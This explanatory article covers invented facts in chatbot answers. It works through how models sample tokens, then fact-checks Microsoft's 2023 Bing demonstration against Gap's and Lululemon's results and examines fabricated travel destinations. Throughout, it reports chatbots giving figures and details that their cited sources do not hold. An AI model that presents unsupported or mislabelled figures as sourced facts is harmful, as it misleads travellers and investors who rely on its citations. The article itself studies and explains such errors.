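# Invented facts in AI-written travel plans and financial summaries: what they are, why fluent answers contain them, and how they are detected

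## How a chatbot produces a travel plan or a financial summary

A chatbot is a program that answers written requests in ordinary prose. The best-known ones in 2026, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to generate new text. People use chatbots for tasks such as planning holidays and summarizing a company's quarterly results. The answers usually read well, but some of the statements in them are false or unsupported. Researchers call such statements hallucinations when they sound plausible.

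A travel plan may include a canyon that does not exist, or schedule a visit to a real museum an hour after it closes. A financial summary may contain a profit margin that appears nowhere in the company's accounts, or one from a different quarter. A plan can also omit necessary information, such as the permit required for a hiking trail. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made errors in both a travel plan and a financial summary during the same public demonstration in February 2023. A language model produces a wrong closing time through the same steps as a right one, so such an error does not mean the model has malfunctioned.

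### One token at a time

A chatbot writes a travel plan or a financial summary one token at a time. A token is a whole word or a piece of one, and in Anthropic's Claude models it represents about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. A model's full vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model computes the probability that each token in this vocabulary comes next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer, or until the answer reaches a length limit.

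Suppose an itinerary has got as far as "The museum closes at". The table shows made-up probabilities for what follows, on the simplifying assumptions that each time is a single token and that only four times are in the running. The middle column holds the model's own probabilities. (The outer two show the effect of a setting called temperature, explained below.)

| Next token | Low temperature (0.5) | Model's own probabilities (1) | High temperature (2) |
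|---|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m. | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| 6 p.m. | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| 4 p.m. | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| 8 p.m. | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Suppose the museum closes at 6 p.m. All four times make a grammatical sentence, and neither the grammar nor the tone shows which one is correct. This procedure is very good at avoiding mistakes like "The museum closes at purple", which would have a probability near zero. But the 50% probability for 5 p.m. may reflect little more than the fact that many museums close at five.

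Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities. In the middle column, it produces a wrong closing time seven times in ten. A model's calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Even a well-calibrated model could print "5 p.m." here with no sign of doubt, because the reader sees only the chosen token, not the probabilities.

The probabilities themselves start out as raw scores. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. The conversion formula is

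p(i) = e^(z_i / τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j / τ)

where z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the candidate tokens, and τ is the temperature. With τ at 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. They add up to 11.22, so "cat" gets 7.39/11.22, or about 66%, "ball" 24% and "car" 10%.

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between candidates, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Barolo notes that always taking the top token makes text dull and repetitive, while sampling from the full range lets in enough unlikely tokens to make it incoherent, so most systems use a setting in between. A lower temperature makes answers more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the most likely token is also the correct one. In the museum example, lowering the temperature raises the chance of a wrong time from 70% to 75% because the most likely token is wrong. Some developers have removed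 the setting; OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the controls that have no effect on this model.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of the draw in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn. Each answer had the requested format, and anyone who asked just once would have seen a single, definite date.

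Once the model has written "5 p.m." in the itinerary, that time becomes part of the text from which it computes everything that follows. The next sentence may well advise visitors to arrive by 3:30 p.m., and the one after that may put dinner at 6 p.m. These details are consistent with one another, but they all depend on a time that was sampled at random and happened to be wrong.

### Two stages of training

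The probabilities come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a huge body of text, and they adjust the weights slightly whenever the model gave the actual token a low probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. Dolma, a training collection that its makers have published in full, contains three trillion tokens, of which 85.3% come from a general archive of web pages, according to Barolo.

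This stage produces a base model. In the words of Kalai and colleagues, it "learns the distribution of language in a large text corpus", meaning how likely different texts are. Likely text is often true, since people write down many true things, but it can be false. A base model also makes a poor assistant because it treats a request as text to continue. Given "Plan me a day in San Francisco", it might produce a second traveller's question, as on a web forum, instead of a plan.

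Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot that answers requests. Developers first train it on examples of requests paired with good responses. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, people wrote about 13,000 of these examples. Next, people rank several responses to the same request. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the chatbot's weights to make responses with high predicted rankings more probable. Anthropic uses this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for Claude.

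Post-training often aims partly to reduce hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues point out, though the result depends heavily on how the scoring treats a guess compared with an "I don't know". After post-training, an assistant still writes one token at a time, drawing every part of an itinerary, including the headings and advice, from a probability distribution over the next token. Many recent models also generate intermediate working before the answer in the same way.

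### Memory, context and tools

A closing time or a profit figure can enter an answer from either the model's memory or its context. The memory is whatever training has stored in the model's weights. The context is the text available to the model as it answers: the user's request, any documents that came with it, any search results, and the answer so far.

A chatbot's weights store a tendency to produce some tokens after others, not a list of museums with their hours. Barolo stresses that models do not retrieve facts from a knowledge base. The tendency can be strong and reliable for a fact that thousands of web pages repeat, but it may be weaker for the winter hours of a small-town museum, which may have appeared on only two pages, one of them old. The model's memory also stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date when its developers finished collecting text. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August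 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, so its memory was already ten months out of date at release. In that time, a museum could have changed its hours, and any US-listed company would have published several sets of results.

Context can fill such gaps. The amount of text a model can handle at a time is limited by its context window, which for GPT-5 was up to 400,000 tokens, many times the length of a results announcement. If the context includes the museum's own page, which gives the closing time as 6 p.m., the probability of "6 p.m." might rise from 30% to 97% (these numbers are also illustrative). Errors remain possible even with the right document in the context, because the page shifts the probabilities and the model does not copy the time the way a spreadsheet copies a cell.

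Users can paste text into the context themselves, but the text increasingly comes from tools. Barolo gives the example of a question about today's weather in Vienna, which a model cannot answer from training alone. A model with access to a weather service generates a short structured request that names the service and the city. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model then uses it to write its answer.

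Web search follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains to developers that Claude writes a query, Anthropic's servers run it, and the results go into the context. These steps can repeat if necessary before Claude writes an answer with citations. In newer versions, Claude can also write code that filters the results first, so only part of what the search found reaches the context.

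A search happens only if the model's output calls for one. Anthropic's guidance is that Claude searches for things that are recent or likely to have changed, and answers directly when a request draws on "stable knowledge". Opening hours should therefore trigger a search, and developers can steer the model towards searching more readily. But the model still makes the choice anew for each request, and an answer from memory can look much like one from a search, apart from the citations.

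Maps tools do a similar job for places. Google's *Grounding with Google Maps* service lets developers' Gemini models fetch addresses, reviews and opening hours from a database of over 250 million places. One of the sample requests is for a day in San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, a museum and a nice dinner. The service is off unless a developer switches it on, and Google warns that its information "may differ from actual conditions", so a restaurant that closed last week may still be listed as open.

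### How the two tasks differ

A plan for a day in San Francisco draws on many small local facts, each with its own source, such as the museum's hours on that weekday, the bus from there to the bridge, and whether the restaurant takes bookings. Some of these facts change with the season. Anthropic expects a single fact to take one to three searches, so a model that separately looked up the closing times of twelve stops would run 12 to 36 searches, not counting any for bus times.

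Different travel plans can be good for the same trip. Two experienced guides might propose days with no stops in common, and neither would be wrong. This makes it hard to grade a plan as a whole, even though each closing time it lists is either right or wrong.

A financial summary usually starts from one document. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains in *How to Read an 8-K* that many American companies announce their results in a press release and file it with the SEC at the same time, attached to a form called an 8-K. Full financial statements follow in a quarterly report (10-Q) or an annual one (10-K). Each figure in a summary has one correct value, even though writers may disagree about which figures matter most.

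A financial figure has one right value only under a specific label. Gap Inc. (2022), the American clothing company whose results Microsoft used in the Bing demonstration, announced net sales of $4.04 billion for the three months to 29 October 2022. The same release gives net sales of $1.04 billion for "Gap", which here means the Gap brand without sister brands such as Old Navy. Both numbers are correct and they differ by one digit, but a summary that swapped them would be badly wrong even though both came from the release.

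### The accounting terms

Most of the terms in such a release describe what is left of a company's revenue after various costs. The SEC's *What is an income statement?* gives sample accounts for a business with revenue of $835,000. It spends $250,000 on the goods it sells, which leaves a gross profit of $585,000, a gross margin of 70%. Subtracting overheads of $210,000 leaves an operating profit of $375,000, an operating margin of 45%. After interest and tax, net income is $291,000. If the business had 100,000 shares, its earnings per share would be $2.91.

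| Term | Meaning | Gap Inc., third quarter of fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods | 37.4% reported, 38.7% adjusted |
| Operating margin | Share of revenue left after overheads as well | 4.6% reported, 3.9% adjusted |
| Diluted earnings per share | Net income per share, also counting shares that could come from converting other securities | $0.77 reported, $0.71 adjusted |
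| Basis point | One hundredth of a percentage point | Adjusted gross margin fell 320 basis points in a year, or 3.2 percentage points |
| Reported figure | A result under the official accounting rules, known in the US as GAAP | Operating income of $186 million |
| Adjusted figure | The same result with certain items, usually one-offs, taken out | Operating income of $156 million |
| Guidance | Management's own forecast | Fourth-quarter net sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage |

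Reported and adjusted figures are the easiest to mix up. Gap's reported operating income of $186 million included a gain of $83 million from the sale of a British distribution centre and a charge of $53 million for its Yeezy Gap clothing line. Excluding both gives an adjusted operating income of $156 million. The adjustments lowered the operating margin but raised the gross margin, which only the charge had affected, so whether a margin is higher or lower doesn't show whether it is adjusted. In *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), SEC staff say that a company can mislead investors by giving an adjusted figure the same name as an official one, even if the calculation is correct. They also caution that one company's adjusted figures are not always comparable with another's.

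Guidance is the only item in the table that concerns the future. Corporate Finance Institute's *Earnings Guidance* describes it as management's estimates of items such as revenue, margins and earnings, which most public companies provide voluntarily. According to Deloitte's *SEC Seeks Input on Quarterly Reports and Earnings Releases*, a press release can include guidance that the more formal 10-Q does not. A chatbot with only the 10-Q in its context might therefore have no guidance to summarise, and any forecast in its answer would then have come from somewhere else.

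## The 2023 Bing demonstration checked against its sources

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, to journalists at its headquarters near Seattle. The new Bing combined web search with a chatbot that ran on a language model from OpenAI. In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) promised that the product could summarise a long financial report and compare the results with a competitor's. It also promised that Bing "cites all its sources", so readers could check the answers.

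Kniskern, in *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*, recounts that Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who gave the demonstration, told the audience his searches were real but dated from the day before. Microsoft had therefore seen these answers before it showed them. Mehdi began with short questions about Mexican painters, a Super Bowl party and whether a love seat would fit in a Honda. He then moved on to three longer tasks:

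- He asked for the pros and cons of the three best-selling vacuum cleaners for pet owners.
- He asked for a five-day plan for a trip to Mexico City "for me and my family", and followed it with "Where is the nightlife?", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI Event LIVE Blog*.
- He asked for the "key takeaways" from Gap's latest results, and then for a comparison with Lululemon, a Canadian maker of sports clothing.

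Within about a week, Dmitri Brereton, an independent search engine researcher, had compared the answers with their sources. He published his findings on dkb.blog in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). According to Kniskern, Brereton had no complaint about the short questions but found errors in all three of the longer tasks. Others had also spotted errors, and a dispute followed over who deserved the credit.

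### Gap's results

The financial summary is the easiest part to check, because Gap's release of 17 November 2022 covers the same quarter and Brereton quoted Bing's sentences in full. The table compares Bing's sentences with the release.

| Item | Bing's summary | Gap's release |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Comparable sales | Up 1% | Up 1% |
| Gross margin | 37.4%, labelled as adjusted | 37.4% reported, 38.7% adjusted |
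| Merchandise margin | Down 370 basis points | Down 480 reported, down 370 adjusted |
| Operating margin | 5.9%, labelled as adjusted | 4.6% reported, 3.9% adjusted |
| Diluted earnings per share | $0.42, labelled as adjusted | $0.77 reported, $0.71 adjusted |
| Full-year sales forecast | Growth in the low double digits | None |
| Full-year operating margin forecast | About 7% | None |
| Full-year earnings forecast | $1.60 to $1.75 a share | None |

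The sales figures are correct, and their wording is almost identical to Gap Inc.'s. Bing described the 37.4% gross margin as "adjusted for impairment charges related to Yeezy Gap", but that is the margin before the adjustment. The same sentence said that merchandise margin, which is the margin on the goods before rent and other shop costs, fell by 370 basis points, which is Gap's adjusted figure. A reader would have wrongly taken both numbers as adjusted.

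Further down, the summary gives two figures, 5.9% and $0.42, that the release does not report as results for the quarter under any label. Bing described both as adjusted for "restructuring costs", but Gap made no such adjustment that quarter. Brereton also found that Bing's comparison with Lululemon had the wrong values for Gap's cash, which was $679 million, and inventory, which was $3.04 billion. He did not record the values Bing gave.

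### Looking for the stray figures

Brereton called the 5.9% "completely made up". A newsletter, Smoking Robot's *AI Fighter Jets, Viral Lies, Elon, and more*, found a way to derive it. Adding the $53 million Yeezy charge back to Gap's reported operating income of $186 million, but leaving in the $83 million gain on the British distribution centre, gives

(186 + 53) / 4,040 = 5.9%

The newsletter concluded that Bing "did its own math" and that its statement was correct. The sum works and fits the words "adjusted for impairment charges", but whether the model did this calculation is a guess. Adding and subtracting three amounts in different combinations gives several possible margins, and one of them could match the stated figure by chance.

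Even if the derivation is right, calling the statement correct is generous. Gap's own adjusted margin excludes both the gain and the charge, and investors would compare Bing's figure with Gap's adjusted margins for other quarters. The previous quarter's was 1.7%, so using Bing's 5.9% instead of the true 3.9% would make the improvement appear to be 4.2 percentage points rather than 2.2.

No similar calculation gives $0.42. Bing also described the earnings as adjusted for "tax impacts", and Gap's adjusted $0.71 does include a tax benefit of about $0.33, but removing it leaves $0.38. Gap Inc. (2018) did report diluted earnings of $0.42 a share for the first quarter of fiscal 2018, but the operating margin that quarter was 6.1%, which doesn't match the one Bing gave. A two-digit match is also weak evidence, because Gap publishes earnings per share four times a year, often in both reported and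 adjusted versions, and many of these figures are below a dollar. The reported figure for the first quarter of fiscal 2021, for example, was $0.43.

The earnings forecast has a much better match. On 27 May 2021, Gap Inc. (2021) raised its forecast of adjusted earnings for fiscal 2021 to between $1.60 and $1.75 a share. Bing gave the same range, also as a full-year forecast of earnings per share, so coincidence is a less likely explanation here than for the $0.42. If the range came from this forecast, Bing's summary presented a forecast for fiscal 2021 as one for fiscal 2022, about twenty months after Gap had issued it.

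The other figures in Bing's forecast do not match Gap's May 2021 forecast. Gap expected an operating margin of about 6%, while Bing's summary gave about 7%. Gap expected sales to grow by a percentage in the low to mid twenties, while Bing's summary gave the low double digits. Neither of Bing's figures appears as a full-year forecast in Gap's August or November 2022 releases either. They may come from another document or have no source.

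Bing's sentence also included the claim that Gap had "reaffirmed" its full-year guidance. Gap had withdrawn its outlook for the fiscal year on 25 August, citing a change of chief executive and an uncertain economy (Gap Inc., 2022). It still gave estimates for a few items, such as capital spending of about $650 million. In November it repeated the capital spending estimate but gave no new full-year forecast for sales, operating margin or earnings per share.

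Gap's sales fell 8% in the second quarter and rose only 2% in the third, and in November the company forecast that fourth-quarter sales might fall. For full-year sales to grow even 10%, first-quarter sales would have had to be more than 50% above the $4 billion of a year earlier. An investor who followed the company would probably have questioned a claim of such growth.

### The comparison with Lululemon

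Brereton quoted Bing's figures for three of Lululemon's results. None matches the release that Lululemon published on 8 December 2022 for the third quarter of its fiscal 2022. All three are closer to the results for the second quarter of fiscal 2021, which Lululemon (2021) announced in September 2021.

| Item | Bing's comparison | The right quarter (third of fiscal 2022) | An older quarter (second of fiscal 2021) |
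|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| Operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% | 20.1% reported, 20.6% adjusted |
| Diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 | $1.59 reported, $1.65 adjusted |

Only the $1.65 matches exactly. The operating margin is off by 0.1 percentage points and the gross margin by 0.6. The third quarter of fiscal 2021 fits worse, although a search could easily confuse the same quarter of two successive years. Its gross margin was 57.2%, and its earnings were $1.44 a share, or $1.62 adjusted.

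Bing's comparison did get Lululemon's cash ($352.6 million) and inventory ($1.7 billion) right, according to Brereton. Cash had fallen by almost two thirds in a year and inventory had nearly doubled, so the correct values must have come from a recent document. The same answer therefore combined current balance-sheet figures with margins and earnings that were not current.

Lululemon was far more profitable than Gap on either set of numbers, so a reader could still tell which company had the higher margin. But anyone using Bing's figures to value Lululemon's shares would have started from earnings 17.5% too low.

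### What a match can prove

The two exact matches of the most specific kind, Gap's range and Lululemon's $1.65, both come from 2021. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces instructions that users had coaxed out of the chatbot, known internally as Sydney. According to these instructions, the model's built-in knowledge was current only until "some point in the year of 2021". Willison at first thought the model might have invented the document, but several people had obtained much the same text by different methods. Microsoft also confirmed that Sydney was an internal code name, as Warren reports in *Microsoft’s Bing AI, like Google’s, also made dumb mistakes during first demo*.

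If the date is right, the sales figure of $4.04 billion must have come from text in the model's context rather than its training data, because Gap announced it in November 2022. The forecast of $1.60 to $1.75 had been public since May 2021, so it could have come from the training data or, equally, from an old press release that the search brought up. A match shows only that the number appeared in an earlier document, and nobody outside Microsoft could see what text was in the model's context.

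The near misses for Lululemon are slight evidence that the figures came from memory. A model with the 2021 release in its context would have had the exact margins, so 20.7% in place of 20.6% looks more like imprecise recall. This is still conjecture, and the inference fails if the two margins appear together in some other document.

Another possibility, which fits the Gap summary but not the Lululemon one, is that the model received only the opening lines of each release. Gap's release begins with sales and gross margin, which Bing's summary reproduced more or less faithfully. Operating margin, earnings per share and the outlook come later, so the model would have had to get them from somewhere else. In the Lululemon answer, however, the correct figures were cash and inventory, which appear well below the margins in the release.

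The leaked instructions also required the model to use only facts from the search results when those results were incomplete. If Microsoft had these instructions in place when Mehdi recorded his searches, they did not prevent a summary with at least four figures that are not in the release.

Warren, who covers Microsoft for The Verge, had a similar experience when he asked Bing for film listings in London's Leicester Square. In February 2023, the answer listed *Spider-Man: No Way Home* and *The Matrix Resurrections*, both released in 2021, as still showing. It cited two cinema chains whose own listings were correct, and the citations made the old films look current.

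### The vacuum cleaner

In its comparison of vacuum cleaners, Bing listed three drawbacks of the Bissell Pet Hair Eraser Handheld Vacuum: limited suction, noise that could scare pets, and a "short cord length of 16 feet". It cited an article from HGTV, an American home-improvement channel. Brereton read the article, found nothing in it about suction, noise or a cord, and pointed out that the product had no cord.

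However, Bissell sells two products under the same name, one cordless and one with a 16-foot cord, and Brereton later added a note to dkb.blog acknowledging this. The HGTV article linked to the cordless version. Brereton now thought that Bing should have described the cordless best-seller but had described the corded version instead. Warren came to much the same view, suggesting that Bing had drawn on several sources without listing them all.

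Smoking Robot found versions of the other complaints in customer reviews. One buyer mentioned that the noise startled a cat, and a common complaint about the cordless model was that its suction weakened after about 15 minutes. The drawbacks therefore had some basis on the web, which is more than Brereton first allowed, but none in the article that Bing cited. Bing's answer would also have wrongly told a shopper who wanted the cordless model that it had a cord.

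### The bars in Mexico City

Brereton checked the answer about nightlife but not the five-day plan, so we can learn little from the demonstration about how well Bing could put together an itinerary. He looked up five venues using photographs, reviews and social media, which are weaker evidence than a company's accounts. A bar can be busy but have little presence online, and whether it is cosy is a matter of taste.

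The checkable claim about Cecconi's Bar was that it had a website where customers could book a table and read the menu. Brereton wrote that it had no such site. He also doubted that the bar was cosy, but he based this only on some pictures.

Primer Nivel Night Club, which Bing's answer described as popular with a young crowd, was the most puzzling case. Brereton found one review on TripAdvisor, from 2014, and the latest on Facebook was from 2016. He found no mention of the club on TikTok, where one popular with young people might be expected to appear. He suspected that the model had made up all the details. The evidence doesn't settle whether it had, or whether the club was still open, but none of it supports the description.

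Bing's answer described the bar El Almacén as having "no ratings or reviews yet", when it had about 500 reviews on Google. Smoking Robot reasonably suggested that this was because the bar had no reviews on TripAdvisor, where Bing appeared to be getting its data. If so, the statement was true only of TripAdvisor, but the answer didn't include that limit. A reader could easily conclude that the bar was new or little visited, when it was one of the oldest gay bars in the city.

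Bing's answer described the bar as rustic and charming, which Brereton was willing to accept, but gave no hint that it was a gay bar. Smoking Robot dismissed the missing details as "very subjective". That may be fair for charm, but whether somewhere is a gay bar is an ordinary fact, and one that both people looking for such a bar and people looking for something else would want to know. Leaving it out can mislead visitors even if the rest of the description is accurate.

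The answer repeated the line about missing reviews for a bar called El Marra, which had plenty online. Brereton thought the opening hours given in the answer might also be wrong, but he didn't provide the correct ones. The fifth venue, Guadalajara de Noche, was the only one whose description he accepted without reservation.

### Mistakes in the corrections

Several people who corrected Bing also made mistakes. Brereton wrote that Gap's merchandise margin had fallen by 480 basis points after adjustment, and so marked Bing's figure of 370 as an error. He had swapped the reported decline (480) with the adjusted one (370), as the table above shows.

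He then gave Gap's operating margin as 4.6% including the impairment charge and 3.9% excluding it. But the 3.9% also excludes the gain on the distribution centre. Excluding only the impairment gives 5.9%, the figure he had said Bing made up.

Brereton contrasted Bing's forecast of full-year growth with Gap's warning of a mid-single-digit fall in sales, without noticing that the warning applied only to the fourth quarter. He also began his discussion by saying that Bing had got "all the numbers wrong", but soon afterwards described Bing's first sentence as "totally correct".

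Press coverage of the demonstration added new errors. In Fortune, *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) corrected Bing's operating margin for Lululemon from 20.7% to 19.4%, but the right figure was 19.0%. Gordon had used the adjusted margin that Lululemon reported for the third quarter of the previous fiscal year, which the newer release repeats for comparison. The article also described Bing's sales forecast as one for the coming quarter, though Bing's sentence referred to the full year.

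Willison repeated the claim that the vacuum cleaner had no cord, then added a correction with an apology to Bing. Warren took Brereton's mistake about the cord as a sign of how hard it is to judge the quality of such answers. Smoking Robot caught several of these errors but went too far in calling most of Brereton's conclusions "flat-out wrong". It had not addressed the $0.42 or any of the Lululemon figures, and it called the forecast a draw while conceding that Gap had withdrawn its projections in August.

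After all the corrections, Bing's figure of 370 basis points is right and its 5.9% is debatable. The gross margin label, Gap's earnings per share, the full-year forecast and all three Lululemon figures in the table are still wrong.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft did not contest the findings. In a statement to CNN, quoted in Kelly's *Microsoft’s Bing AI demo called out for several errors*, the company said it had analysed Brereton's report and recognised "that there is still work to be done". It said it expected mistakes during the preview period and wanted users' feedback to help improve the models. Microsoft did not explain in the statement where any particular figure had come from.

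CNN also ran its own tests. When asked for Meta's fourth-quarter results, Bing gave a list introduced with the words "according to the press release". The list showed revenue of $34.12 billion, up from the year before, but Meta's actual revenue was $32.17 billion and had fallen. In an answer about baby cribs, Bing listed a water-resistant mattress pad as a feature of one model, but the cited article did not mention it. CNN made these requests on the live product, so the errors were not limited to the searches Microsoft had recorded for its event.

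A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft reviewed the first seven days in *The new Bing & Edge*. Microsoft reported that users had given 71% of the answers a thumbs up and praised the citations for making facts easier to check. For questions that called for exact answers, "such as numbers from financial reports", it planned to send the model four times as much grounding data, which is text from search results that the model uses to write its answer. It was also considering a switch that would let users choose between more precise and more creative answers.

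Giving the model more text might have helped with the operating margin and earnings per share, if it had not received the lines containing those figures. More text is less likely to have helped with the gross margin. Gap's release gives the reported 37.4% and the adjusted 38.7% in a single sentence, each with its label, but Bing's summary called the 37.4% figure adjusted.

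## What counts as an invented fact

Researchers define "hallucination" in two competing ways. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, a false statement that reads like a true one, which excludes gibberish and spelling mistakes. Applying this definition requires knowing what is true. They also mention a common alternative, under which a hallucination is any output "not grounded in the training data" or in the prompt, so applying it requires knowing what the training data and prompt contained.

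The two definitions agree about most errors but not all. Take again the museum that closes at 6 p.m.:

| | The model had text giving this time | The model had no such text |
|---|---|---|
| The time is right | It repeats "6 p.m." from the museum's current page | It guesses "6 p.m." and is lucky |
| The time is wrong | It repeats "5 p.m." from an old page | It guesses "5 p.m." |

The bottom row contains plausible falsehoods, and the right-hand column contains ungrounded statements. A correct guess is a hallucination only under the second definition, because it is true but has no basis. Only the first definition covers a false claim copied accurately from an outdated page, since the page gives the claim a basis.

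A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, but a blind guess at a museum's closing time is often right, because most museums close at one of a few hours. A traveller who checks one closing time and finds it correct has therefore learned little about whether the next one will be correct.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often models make errors. The limit holds under both definitions because they assume that the training data contain no errors, so a false statement can't be grounded in them. The real web has many old and mistaken pages, so a false statement can be grounded in training data and count as invented under only one of the definitions.

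Readers can seldom see what text a model had, but they can check the claims in its answer against reliable records. A claim is a statement that someone can check on its own. It is unsupported if neither the source cited for it nor any other reliable record supports it. The lucky guess is supported, since the museum's own page confirms it. The time from the old page is unsupported, because an old page is not a reliable record of current hours.

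One sentence can contain several claims. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek's answer gave a title, a university (Harvard) and a year (2005), which makes three claims to check. None of the chatbots gave the right title or year (2001), although ChatGPT's answer was only one year out.

### Contradicting a text or adding to it

An older distinction comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues called an error intrinsic if the summary misrepresented something in the document, and extrinsic if it added something not in the document. Bing's summary of Gap's results made an intrinsic error when it called a gross margin "adjusted" that the release gives as unadjusted, and an extrinsic error when it added a full-year earnings forecast.

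Under this definition, an extrinsic hallucination can be true. If a summary of a results announcement added the correct name of the company's founder, the addition would count as one. But Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the additions in the summaries they studied were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations a little differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. For example, they asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which can be answered from the prompt alone. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality, so the founder's correct name would no longer count. Two studies using different definitions could therefore report different rates of extrinsic hallucination for the same set of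 summaries.

The distinction is useful when there is a document to compare the text with. It is much less useful for a travel plan written from a one-line request, because nearly everything in the plan is an addition, including the good advice.

### Invented, misplaced and outdated facts

False claims can also be sorted by what, if anything, their content is true of. An invented fact is not true of any place, product or period, a misplaced fact is true of a different one, and an outdated fact used to be true.

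ZME Science gives examples of the last two. Judy Gauthier, who works for the sightseeing company Go City, took her family to Laurel Falls in the Smoky Mountains on a chatbot's recommendation. She later learned from Facebook that the trail had been closed for 18 months, so the recommendation was outdated. When she asked about swimming in San Sebastián, Spain, the chatbot warned her of shark attacks. It had apparently confused the beach with the city's aquarium, which has sharks, so the warning was a misplaced fact.

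The difference matters when checking an answer with a quick search. A search for an invented place should find nothing, but a search for a misplaced or outdated fact often finds a genuine page that contains it, which a hurried reader may take as confirmation. Someone who looked up Bing's $1.65 for Lululemon's quarterly earnings could have found that figure in a real Lululemon release, for a quarter more than a year earlier.

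Four travel cases from 2025 and 2026 show how well these categories work on real errors.

### The Sacred Canyon of Humantay

In September 2025 the BBC reported on two tourists in Peru who planned to hike without a guide to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". QOSHE's *AI is sending people to places that don't exist* (2025) reproduces the opening of the BBC article. The story came from Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs Evolution Treks Peru and overheard the pair discussing their plans while he was in a rural town preparing for a trek. They showed him a screenshot that was "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives", and he recognised at once that the canyon did not exist.

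Gongora Meza said that the name combined two places that had "no relation to the description". They may be Humantay Lake and the Sacred Valley, both popular destinations in the Cusco region. The canyon is an invented fact even though its name is made of real parts. If the description had fitted the lake, the error would have been closer to a misplaced fact, because the answer would have described a real place under the wrong name.

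The tourists had paid nearly $160 to get to a country road near the town of Mollepata. Gongora Meza also warned that people who follow such advice can end up at 4,000 metres with no oxygen and no phone signal, but did not describe anyone being stranded. The OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru*, an incident record labelled "AI generated", presents the possible danger as something that happened, with tourists "stranded in remote areas".

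The evidence for the story is thin. The blogger fialka, in *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, found it odd that two hikers would pay so much to reach a trail they had never looked up on a map. She wrote to the BBC's journalist, who confirmed that the story came from the guide's own experience and that he had given no further proof. fialka suspected that the guide, who sells treks, was partly promoting himself, though she readily believed that a chatbot could make up such a place. The story is a good illustration of an invented fact but weak evidence for much else.

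### The last ropeway down Mount Misen

In the same BBC article, Dana Yao, who writes a blog about travel in Japan, described a smaller error. In 2025 she and her husband used ChatGPT to plan a hike up Mount Misen, on the island of Itsukushima. They set off at 3 p.m., as the plan advised, to reach the summit for sunset. They meant to come down by ropeway, or cable car, and ChatGPT had given 5:30 p.m. as the last departure. When they wanted to leave, the service had stopped for the day and they were stranded on the summit, according to the text that QOSHE reproduces.

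The mountain and the ropeway are real, and the rest of the couple's day on the island had gone well. The one wrong time caused trouble because the plan for a sunset hike depended on there still being a way down afterwards. fialka found this story easier to believe than the one from Peru, and pointed out that the couple could have checked the time on the official website or at the station.

The type of error is less clear. If the ropeway used to run until 5:30 p.m., the time was outdated. If it runs until then in another season, the time was misplaced. If it has never run until then, the time was probably invented. Yao's account doesn't show which of these happened, but old timetables might.

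The case also shows a weakness in the definitions. Some ropeway surely closes at 5:30 p.m., so on a strict reading no closing time is "true of nothing". The same applies to most short numbers, such as the $0.42 in Bing's summary of Gap's results. Calling such a value misplaced requires some evidence linking it to the thing it is true of, such as a summer timetable for the same ropeway. Otherwise, it is safer to call the claim unsupported without saying where it came from.

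### The Weldborough hot springs

According to The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI*, the website Tasmania Tours published an AI-generated article with AI-generated pictures in July 2025. The article listed the seven best hot springs experiences for 2026 in Tasmania, an island state of Australia. One entry was "Weldborough Hot Springs", which the article called a "tranquil haven" and a favourite with hikers. Tourists who went looking for the springs may not have used a chatbot themselves.

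Weldborough is a small rural town in north-east Tasmania. Euronews (2026) reported that it has never had hot springs, so the entry cannot be an outdated fact. Great Walks' *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don’t exist* points out that the tour website's article didn't give directions, and visitors went to the local hotel to ask the way. The same list included a real attraction, Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs in the south of the island. A reader who recognised Hastings would have had some reason to trust the other entries.

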